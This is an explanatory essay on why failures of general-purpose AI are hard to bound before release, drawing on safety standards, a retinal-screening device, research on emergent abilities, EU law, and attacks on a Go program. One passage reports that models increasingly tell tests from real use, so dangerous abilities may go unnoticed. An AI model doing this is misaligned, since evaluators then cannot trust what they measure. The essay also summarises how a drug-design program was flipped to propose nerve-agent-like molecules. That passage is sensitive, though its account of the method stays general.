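# Generality and the difficulty of bounding the failures of general-purpose AI in advance

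## How engineers bound failure, and what generality means

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, including tasks its developer did not plan for. For example, the models behind ChatGPT and Claude can each draft a contract, explain a rash, repair a program or translate a menu. A narrow system does one task, or a small fixed set of tasks, with a fixed type of input and output. Safety engineering developed around products with a known purpose, such as aircraft, reactors and medical devices. To keep failures within limits, engineers usually start by writing down what the product is for and where it will run.

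Because a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose to write down, many writers conclude that nobody can say before release how it will fail, how often, or how badly. Others attribute the difficulty to how powerful the model is or how freely it can act, and some think ordinary computers pose much the same problem and that people have learned to live with it. To judge between these views, it helps to know how engineers usually bound failure and what that lets them promise.

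### The assurance sequence

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, sets out the ordinary procedure. It starts with the product's likely users and its "intended use", which is the use for which the maker offers it and against which others judge its safety. The intended use is determined from the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, from generally understood patterns of usage.

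Besides the intended purpose, engineers consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, people stand on chairs, so a chair maker should test for standing as well as sitting, even if the leaflet says "for sitting".

For automated systems, engineers also write down the conditions under which the system is meant to work properly. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adopts the self-driving car industry's term for these conditions, the operational design domain. Safe driving on a highway in clear weather does not show that a self-driving car will be safe on city streets or in snow.

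Once the team has written down the system's purpose and domain, it lists hazards and failure modes. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a blade, a high voltage or a wrong diagnosis. A failure, in the definition Khlaaf follows, is a system's inability to perform a required function, or to perform it within specified limits. A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, rather than a single occurrence. Hazards and failures overlap only partly, since a saw that works as designed can still cut off a finger.

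*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard structured methods engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. In failure mode and effects analysis, they break the system into elements and identify how each could fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. In a hazard and operability study, they apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a process to find deviations from the design intent. Engineers can't get far with either method until someone has settled what the design intent is.

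The team next estimates the risk of each hazard, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and compares it with what society will tolerate in that context. If the risk is too high, the team adds safeguards in a fixed order of preference: design changes that reduce or remove the hazard, then guards, then instructions. ISO/IEC put them in this order because guards break or get bypassed and people don't read instructions. The team repeats the process until the risk that remains after safeguards, called the residual risk, is tolerable.

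ISO/IEC say that a safe product protects people from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and that the public is mistaken to read more into the word "safe". Engineers following the procedure don't estimate the risk of a hazard that nobody has recognized, or guard against it.

### Screening retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause vision loss after years without symptoms. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, AI software that checks photographs of the retina for the disease without a doctor reading them. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* states the software's intended purpose in two sentences. Health care providers may use it to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults who have been diagnosed with diabetes but not with retinopathy, and only with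 one camera model, the Topcon NW400.

The full summary, which the medical-software consultancy Innolitics reprints in *IDx-DR*, gives the other details. The users are staff in primary care clinics. Those in the trial had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. The input is two colour photographs of each eye, at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The output is one of two sentences, as the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or screen again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to read, the software returns a notice saying so instead of a result.

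The misuses of IDx-DR are easy to think of, and the label covers them. A clinic might use the software to check for diabetes in people who haven't been diagnosed with it, or give it a scanned print or a picture from another camera. A patient might take a negative result to mean that the whole eye is healthy, but IDx-DR does not check for glaucoma, which people with diabetes may be more likely to get. That patient could go home with glaucoma even though the software worked correctly and found no retinopathy.

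The FDA's table of risks has three rows:

| What can go wrong | Likely harm | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags a healthy patient | Unnecessary further procedures | Clinical testing, software checks, a protocol for technical changes |
| The software clears a sick patient | Late diagnosis and treatment | The same, plus labelling |
| The operator supplies unsuitable photographs | No result, or an unreliable one | Labelling, training, tests with real operators |

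IDx estimated the likelihood of failure in a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert readers using better images. The software had to reach thresholds, set beforehand, of 85.0% for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it flags) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly identifies as not having it). The software flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease (87.4%) and correctly identified 556 of 621 without it (89.5%).

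The margin on the first figure was small. Its confidence interval, 81.9% to 92.9%, extends below the threshold. If all 35 patients who lacked a complete expert reading had been sick, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

The software did better on severe disease. It caught every patient with retinopathy at the more advanced grades, though it missed 3 of 19 in whom a separate scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a case the software missed. Patients with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year, so a false alarm leads to a visit they should make anyway.

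The safeguards follow the order of preference fairly well. Tying the software to one camera is a design measure, the check that withholds a result when the photograph is bad is a guard, and training and labels come last. A patient with the disease still has roughly a one in eight chance of getting the wrong result, and the FDA judged that the benefits of early detection outweighed this risk. Any dispute over that judgement would be about known quantities.

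US law now requires every maker of retinal diagnostic software to carry out a comprehensive hazard analysis, test under the anticipated conditions of use, and print a warning against screening for anything beyond the stated diseases. These requirements appear in eCFR's *Title 21*, the federal rules on food and drugs. The performance thresholds still vary by product. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists a 2022 rival to IDx-DR with thresholds of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, slightly looser than IDx-DR's on missed disease and stricter on false alarms.

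IDx-DR is an AI system, so using machine learning does not by itself prevent engineers from following this sequence. The sequence works neatly here because of its first step. The result of 173 out of 198 applies to adults with diabetes whom trained staff photographed with a particular camera, and it would mean little without those details.

### The same first step with a general assistant

The analysis of a general assistant, meaning a chatbot built on a general-purpose model and open to anyone with an account, starts in the same place. Its users include nurses, schoolchildren, programmers, and people going through a divorce. Its input is any text in most written languages, plus pictures and files. Its output is any text and, where the developer has connected it to other software, actions such as sending an email or running a program. Describing its purpose as "helping people with whatever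 they ask" is accurate but useless, because it excludes nothing. ISO/IEC's fallback, the generally understood pattern of usage, doesn't narrow the purpose either, because people ask the assistant about everything.

Suppose a user uploads a retinal photograph from an unknown camera to a general-purpose assistant and asks whether it looks all right. IDx-DR's label specifies which camera to use, so a photograph from any other camera is outside its purpose. The assistant's purpose has no such limits. Its developer could add "not for medical diagnosis" to the terms of use, but would then need similar exclusions for drug doses, tax, house wiring and many other subjects. People would also keep uploading retinal photographs, so the developer would still have to account for this use as foreseeable misuse.

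The list is long, and what counts as a failure also changes. Failure means not performing a required function, and an assistant's function differs from one request to the next. An invented quotation is a failure in a news article but can be useful in a novel. Misuse is hard to define for a similar reason, since nearly identical persuasive emails to strangers may be marketing or fraud. Ziosi and colleagues call the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, because what a general-purpose model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and what larger system they build it into. They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Other companies also retrain these models for their own purposes, which makes it harder to distinguish maker from user.

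Khlaaf argues that evaluating the risk of general-purpose models is intractable without a stated domain, and she asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Her taxonomy for describing a domain lists 17 sample areas under "application" alone, from arts and culture through law to security and defence. Human health is one of them, and detecting one eye disease with one camera is a tiny part of that area.

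Developers of general-purpose AI can still specify an operational context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given operational context, which need not be limited to one use. The context can specify who may access the model, how, and with which safeguards running. For the most advanced models, Buhl and colleagues expect it will often be many people using the system in open-ended ways. Someone could check whether a deployment stays within that scope, but hazards can't be derived from it as they could from "adults with diabetes, Topcon NW400". In the paper's worked sketch, the hazards come instead from a short list of dangerous capabilities that could lead to catastrophe.

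So the developer can complete the first step but then has nothing to start the second step from.

### Generality, capability and agency

A modern assistant differs from IDx-DR in more than breadth, but the usual vocabulary makes this easy to miss. Buhl and colleagues, following a common definition, describe frontier AI as *highly capable general-purpose* systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This definition combines capability and generality, and when they list their worries about future systems, they add that these may act with increasing agency. An argument about what makes failure hard to bound has to consider these three properties separately.

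Generality is the breadth of tasks and settings in which a system can be used with some success. Several researchers have tried to quantify it, but this informal definition is enough here. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, was quite general. It would attempt a summary, a translation, a quiz answer or a short story, but it was mediocre or worse at nearly all of them. Its only action was to return text.

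Capability is how well a system performs within a given domain, and how difficult a task it can do there. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, is very capable because its predictions for many proteins come close to laboratory measurements. It is also very narrow, since it only predicts structures from amino acid sequences. Because capability is specific to a domain, a broad system has different levels of capability in different domains. For example, an assistant that writes excellent code may read retinal photographs badly.

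Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals through its own actions over many steps without a human approving each one. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner has a fair amount of agency, even though it does only one task and often does it imperfectly. While its owner is out, it moves around a flat for an hour, decides thousands of times where to turn, and returns to its charger.

A 2026 AI assistant that can browse the web and run programs is high on all three, so it is a poor test case for finding out which one makes failures hard to bound in advance.

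### Three senses of "bounded"

People who say that a system's failures can or cannot be "bounded in advance" may have any of three things in mind:

- someone has listed the *kinds* of failure before release;
- someone has capped the *rate* of failure, with evidence that it stays under a stated figure;
- someone has capped the *severity*, so that even the worst failure does no more than a stated amount of harm.

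IDx-DR has some limit on the kinds, rate and severity of its failures. The table of risks lists the kinds, and the trial thresholds cap the rate. The limit on severity is less strict, and much of it comes from factors outside the software, namely the slow course of the disease and the yearly visit to a specialist.

In other fields, engineers can know one of the three without knowing another. Hardware engineers, as Khlaaf describes, know the average time between a component's failures from measurement. A factory that has run ten thousand relays until they broke can state the failure rate without being able to explain every failure. Dam engineers know the main ways dams fail, but this doesn't give them an upper limit on the damage, which depends on how many people live downstream. A prepaid card with fifty pounds on it limits the loss from theft to fifty pounds, even if the thief uses a method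 nobody has thought of yet.

Regulators often set limits that combine the rate and severity of failures. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues applies the same form to AI, requiring the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to stay below one in ten million per year. Because these limits don't specify the kinds of failure, they in principle cover causes that nobody foresaw, but an engineer who has to show that a limit is met will usually go back to a list of causes.

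Failure rates are harder to establish for software than for relays. A relay wears out more or less at random, but a software fault, as Khlaaf points out, is systematic, meaning that it has a definite cause in the design. The same conditions can therefore trigger it repeatedly, and how often it does harm depends on how often people create those conditions. IDx could measure a rate because its label had already specified who would be photographed and how.

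Ziosi and colleagues find that developers of the most advanced general models mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Such a threshold is a proxy for risk and doesn't specify the probability or amount of harm, so on its own it is not a bound in any of the three senses.

Breadth of use affects some of these bounds more clearly than others. It adds to the kinds of failure that engineers must list, though they may still be able to list them all. It makes any failure rate unreliable, because a rate has to be estimated over a stable population of uses. Its effect on severity is much less obvious. A chatbot that will discuss any topic but has no connection to other systems could well do less harm at its worst than a narrow controller wired to a chemical plant. Where a bound does fail, the cause may be the breadth itself, or the capability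 and agency that now tend to come with it.

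## The view that generality itself defeats advance bounds

Put together from several engineers, lawyers and AI researchers, the argument that breadth alone puts a model's failures beyond advance limits goes like this:

1. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose and no stated operating conditions. No bound has fallen yet, but engineers have lost the thing from which they usually derive bounds.
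2. Without a purpose, nobody can write down all the uses before release, so nobody can finish the list of hazards. This removes the bound on *kinds* of failure.
3. Nobody fully knows what the model can do, either. Some abilities come to light only when a user types the right request or a developer trains a larger version. This leaves more gaps in the list of *kinds*, because even a careful search can miss something.
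4. A failure rate holds only for the mix of uses in which somebody measured it, and nobody knows that mix before release. This removes the bound on *rate*.
5. The worst item on an unfinished list may not be the worst thing that can happen. This removes the bound on *severity*.
6. Engineers can estimate what remains after safeguards only for hazards they have recognised. The residual risk of a general-purpose model is therefore of unknown size.

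An unknown risk is not necessarily a large one. The argument applies to GPT-2 as much as to its successors, and GPT-2's remaining risk was probably small. The step about severity is also weaker than the others, because something outside the model can limit the damage.

### Rules that start from a purpose

European product law often depends on a product's specific purpose, which general-purpose AI lacks. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain soil. A manufacturer must follow one standard if the fabric is meant for roads and another if it is meant for dams. They also describe a French court that cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. The difference wouldn't have mattered for most ponies, but the buyer wanted this one for competitions,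 and it was too tall to enter.

A geotextile maker can meet both standards because it knows about roads and dams. Meeting them is harder for the maker of a general-purpose model. Boine and Rolnick point out that GPT-4 can play chess, though badly, even though OpenAI never set out to teach it. It probably learned from records of chess games in its training data.

The draft EU rules that Boine and Rolnick examined required makers of high-risk AI to choose training data suited to the people on whom the system would be used, and to reach a level of accuracy suited to the task. Makers had to do much of this while designing the system, which presupposed that they had already chosen its purpose. Boine and Rolnick conclude that the maker of a general-purpose model cannot comply, because there are too many possible applications and using separate data and methods for each would defeat the point of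 a general model.

They distinguish generality from capability. A more capable system can probably do more things, they write, but the two don't match perfectly, so no capability threshold can define a general-purpose system. They look instead at what people can use the system for, including uses its maker never considered.

Khlaaf makes the engineering version of the claim, arguing that evaluating the risks of these models is intractable because they have so many applications, and therefore so many risks. She doesn't accept the usual substitutes. Most audits of algorithms measure general properties of a system, regardless of where it will be used. Catalogues of possible harms don't show how each harm would arise in a particular field, or how likely it is. And a model can behave as its developers intended and still be unsafe, as a saw can.

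This argument is largely about the labour of assessing uses. It does not depend on uncertainty about what the model can do, and it would be weaker if someone found a way to assess thousands of uses with little work, or if developers offered a model only for stated uses, as Khlaaf proposes.

Engineers following standards usually settle the scope and safety objectives early, then look for hazards. Ziosi and colleagues argue that it is hard to fix the objectives first for the most advanced general-purpose models, because they depend on both the scope and what the hazard search later turns up. They also find the system's boundaries unclear. There is no standard way to list which companies depend on whose software, which leaves blind spots where their products meet. Ziosi and colleagues take a milder position than Khlaaf, calling these open problems and suggesting who should work on them, such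 as regulators, developers and supply-chain experts.

They also describe how many developers report *marginal risk* instead of residual risk. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the new model and the risk at a chosen baseline, such as what a human could do, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. A developer can report a small marginal risk without knowing how large the residual risk is. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But if each AI release only has to be about as risky as the last, and the baseline rises every time, the total risk can grow a lot without anyone recording an unacceptable increase. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the frog in slowly heating water.

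Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not predict its individual moves, but they could be confident that the moves would aim at winning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected a general AI to raise the same difficulty in many fields at once, including in situations its engineers had never imagined. Checking for safe behaviour in every context would then be hopeless, so engineers would have to verify what the system was trying to do. Deep Blue only played chess, so its unpredictability came from skill rather than breadth. Breadth matters because a general system's actions have consequences in places nobody thought to check.

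### What the developer doesn't know about its own model

Too many uses is one difficulty. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, add another, which is that developers may not know what they have built. The team worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They attribute four features to large generative models:

- General performance improves smoothly. Developers train a language model to predict text, and its average error at this, called the *loss*, falls along a regular curve as they add computing power, data and size in the right proportions.
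- Specific abilities can appear abruptly as models grow.
- Inputs are open-ended. Nobody may know about an ability until someone happens to ask for it, as when players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, got it to discuss any topic.
- Outputs are open-ended too. Even with a fixed request, it is hard to say what will come back. When the team asked an assistant for something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and got details of them wrong.

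A company can calculate fairly exactly how a given budget will change the loss, which makes it safe to invest, but oddly it can't calculate which skills it will get for the money. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to the weather on one day. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%.

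They tested the point about inputs on the task of predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. As far as they knew, language models were not in use for this. They believe nobody should use one for it, and chose the task because the harm would be obvious. Their data came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had collected records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, along with their risk scores from a commercial program called COMPAS.

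In each prompt, the team described one defendant by sex, age, charge and criminal record, and asked whether this person would commit another crime within two years. They put 50 example cases with answers before the question and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". They ran the test with and without the defendant's race in the prompt.

Accuracy increased with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, against 66% for COMPAS, and mentioning race made no significant difference. It did make a difference to who suffered from the errors. COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model the ratio was 1.5 without race in the prompt and 2.21 with it. (The language model made this kind of error less often than COMPAS for both groups, so it was more lopsided but not harsher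 overall.)

Ganguli and colleagues note that no algorithm can satisfy all of the many measures of fairness at once, and that they saw no clear trend with model size on a second measure, the ratio of accuracies. They also caution that the court records contain errors and biases, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen in a real courtroom, and that precise comparisons with a proprietary program are always difficult.

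The experiment is good evidence that a general-purpose model can do a job well outside anything its developer planned, so the list of uses does have gaps. It is weaker evidence of surprise, because the researchers went looking for this ability and supplied 50 worked examples to bring it out. The racial disparity also rose smoothly with model size, starting at around 12 billion parameters. In another of their tests, the toxicity of the text that models wrote rose smoothly too. The abrupt jumps they report are in arithmetic, exam-style questions and programming, which they call fairly harmless. None of their examples is both abrupt and harmful, so the claim that a dangerous ability will arrive abruptly remains an extrapolation.

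Some specific abilities were also easy to extrapolate. When the team had language models predict how people would rate films, the error fell steadily as the models got larger. The team extended this trend and calculated that a model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised system, too many for the approach to be worth pursuing.

### Are the jumps real?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called the jumps *emergent* abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They argue that, as a result, nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a developer could test a small model thoroughly and still learn little about the hazards of a larger one.

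Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answer that researchers produce the jumps themselves, through the way they mark the test. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters gets each token right with probability

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c > 0 and α < 0.

This rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose the marker gives a point only if all *L* tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is only an approximation, the chance of a point is p(N) multiplied by itself *L* times. For a five-digit answer the numbers come out like this:

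| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Someone who looks only at the middle column sees a model that can't add, then one that can. The right-hand column shows steady improvement.

They tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing marking, the ability appeared suddenly. When they re-marked the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. Earlier tests had too few questions to detect success rates that low.

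They then examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had claimed on those tests appeared under just two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match with the right answer and the other giving a point for ranking the right option first. The team also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough measure. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

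For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing marking with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer (lower is better). Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that this score can improve when a model has learned nothing. They imagine two models that give the same probabilities whatever the question, one with a score of 1.5 and the other with 0.75. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither knows anything about the subject. A smooth curve may therefore reflect a model becoming less overconfident while it still lacks the skill being tested.

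Du and colleagues propose defining emergent abilities by a model's loss instead of its size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. They report that some abilities appear at a threshold in the loss, and say that the threshold remains when performance is scored with continuous measures. If they are right, this helps developers somewhat, because they can predict loss well. But someone still has to find the threshold for each ability, and there is no data for an ability that no model has shown yet.

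*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, flatly denies that the claimed abilities disappear under other measures. It reports that the jumps persist in tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a different explanation by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and *in-context learning*, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. This explanation would fit the reoffending experiment, which used 50 solved cases.

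The mirage argument from Schaeffer and colleagues weakens the claim that developers can't forecast the abilities on their list. A developer worried about a particular ability, such as writing working attack software, can choose a fine-grained measure and track progress toward that ability over successive models. All-or-nothing scoring still matters, because attack software that is 90% right may do nothing at all, and the people it targets care about the version that runs. More importantly, someone must already have an ability in mind to measure it, so the argument has no bearing on abilities that nobody has listed.

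In 2026, an official assessment still described AI capabilities as hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It says that how models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test scores alone don't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

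Part of this gap comes from breadth. Bengio and colleagues call the models' abilities "jagged" because a system can answer expert science questions but miscount the objects in a picture. A good result in one field is therefore weak evidence about performance in another, even an easier one, so evaluators have to measure the failure rate in each field separately.

Other parts of the difficulty have less to do with breadth. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. A narrow system that could recognise a test would pose the same problem. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This hazard was widely recognised, and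 the companies had identified it themselves but still could not bound it.

### How EU law dealt with a product without a purpose

European lawmakers encountered this argument while drafting the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended purpose, and it classed programs for screening job applicants or estimating whether someone would reoffend as high-risk. Under that draft, a company selling the 52-billion-parameter model from the Anthropic experiment as a reoffending predictor would have faced many safety duties, none of which would have applied if it had sold the same model with no stated purpose.

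Boine and Rolnick trace the attempts to fix this:

- In November 2021 the Council, where national governments sit, proposed to declare that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose and that releasing one therefore triggered no duties.
- In May 2022 it reversed course and proposed to apply most of the high-risk duties to systems that people might use in high-risk ways, unless the maker excluded all such uses in the instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected makers simply to add the sentence.
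- In November 2022 it postponed the question to later, more detailed rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days afterwards.
- In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for makers of *foundation models*, meaning models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. One was to achieve "appropriate" levels of predictability. Boine and Rolnick thought this impossible at the time, because nobody can try every input in every context.

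The EU's 2024 AI Act still classifies AI *systems* by intended purpose, but it adds a separate chapter for general-purpose *models*. It defines these as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. All makers of these models must supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

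Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk specific to a model's *high-impact capabilities*. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The maker must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties took effect for new models in August 2025. The chapter covers a model because of its breadth, but the maker has to search for the worst hazards only if the model is also highly capable, for which training computation is a rough proxy. The lawmakers accepted that their usual method was unworkable for models without a specific purpose, but they didn't treat every general model as dangerous for that reason.

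A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show by other means that they comply with the Act. The part on safety names four systemic risks that every signatory with a model in the higher class must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
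- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also search for systemic risks beyond these four. They list other possible risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using what they know about their own model and similar ones. They then decide which of these are systemic and analyse those alongside the named four.

This is roughly the hazard analysis that engineers carry out for an ordinary product, except that the analyst starts from what the model can do and what society has to lose. A company can at least present its tests for the four named risks and let others criticise them. It can also show that it searched for other risks, but it cannot show that it found them all.

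## The view that narrow systems were never enumerable either

The maker of a narrow system can't show that it found every risk either. The table of risks for the retinal software IDx-DR has three rows, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that there isn't a fourth risk. If engineers never had complete lists of risks for narrow systems, they lose less with a general-purpose model than it seems, and the contrast between narrow and general systems is exaggerated.

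A list of a narrow system's possible failures can be incomplete in two ways. People may use the system for something its maker never considered, or it may fail in an unforeseen way while people use it as intended.

### A drug-design program with its objective reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses machine learning to look for new drugs. Its program MegaSyn proposes new molecules, and other models score them. A molecule normally gains points if the models predict it will act on the intended target in the body, and loses points if they predict it will be toxic.

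A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to tell a conference how such programs could be misused. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the paper that he, Fabio Urbina and two others published about it in 2022. They write that they had never thought about misuse before, even though the company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

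To prepare the talk, the company kept the same approach but reversed one part of the scoring, so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score. It also steered the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the models predicted to be more toxic than any of these.

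Those toxicity figures are only predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods, points out that nobody synthesised or tested any of the new molecules. The review takes the experiment to show how easily someone can redirect a program of this kind, and how many candidates the search then turns up. The experiment didn't show that any particular candidate would work as a weapon, or that anyone could make it.

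Very little changed between the two uses. The same people ran the program, it still produced a list of molecules, and it did not malfunction. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

But the hazard was easy to find. "Reverse" is a standard guide word in hazard and operability studies, and an analyst who applied it to "penalise toxicity" would have found the hazard within a minute. The case shows that capable people left an obvious hazard off their list for years, but it doesn't show that nobody could have listed it.

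### Specialised models in biology

Many specialised tools besides MegaSyn appear open to misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an assessment that the US research institute carried out with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British one. The two institutes rated 57 advanced AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins, by their potential for misuse. They put 13 in the red category, for high concern, and another 15 in amber, for tools that should be reviewed case by case. Those 28 are almost half of the tools assessed, all of which were specialised and presumably built for legitimate research.

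In *Global Risk Index*, a RAND Europe presentation on this work, Zakaria (2026) describes such tools as a different kind of threat from language models. According to *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, people worry that chatbots will lower the skill an attacker needs, whereas some biological tools could advance the science itself and make deadlier attacks possible. GovAI also doubts that rules written for chatbots will cover these tools, because nobody knows how well training computation predicts what they can do. The EU's duty to search for systemic risks wouldn't apply to most of them anyway, since it covers only general-purpose models.

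*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, focuses on tools that help design or engineer something biological, and sets aside many that only classify, interpret or check quality. The main risk it considers is that of an AI agent using the design tools as part of a longer piece of work.

A high rating for misuse potential also falls well short of a measurement of risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. It noted that an attacker would also need materials, laboratory facilities and specialised skills, and it called for research on that whole chain. It still recommended paying more attention to models built or adapted for biology. Mount (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, reports on a June 2025 expert roundtable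 that identified bottlenecks in how people recognise threats in this area.

A stated purpose does little to restrict a tool that anyone can download. Companies already keep many of their biological tools and data private, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), so open tools and data from universities and research institutes are the greater concern. Restricting those could slow medical research. One specialist Axios interviewed suggested tiers of access, with only legitimate scientists getting the data most prone to misuse.

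A system's purpose can also shift in less dramatic ways. In late 2022 Radio City Music Hall in New York turned away a lawyer who had come to the Christmas show with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. The owner, MSG Entertainment, used face recognition for security at its venues. It had also decided to bar lawyers whose firms were suing it, even those not involved in the case. The company only had to add some faces to a list to use the system for this second purpose.

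### Go programs that lose to bad players

Besides unforeseen uses, the argument concerns whether a narrow system's failures are any easier to list when its use never changes. Go programs are a good test because their use is beyond dispute. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A Go program takes in a board position and returns a move or a pass. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, which one might expect to have exposed its weaknesses.

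*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes training a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker had to follow the rules of Go, but during training the team could run a copy of KataGo to see how it would respond to any position. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while ahead on points.

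The team fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it found a quite different way to win. KataGo's stones end up in a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it before KataGo defends it.

This ring attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. The attacker isn't good at Go, and human amateurs beat it. Human experts can learn the attack and use it to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs.

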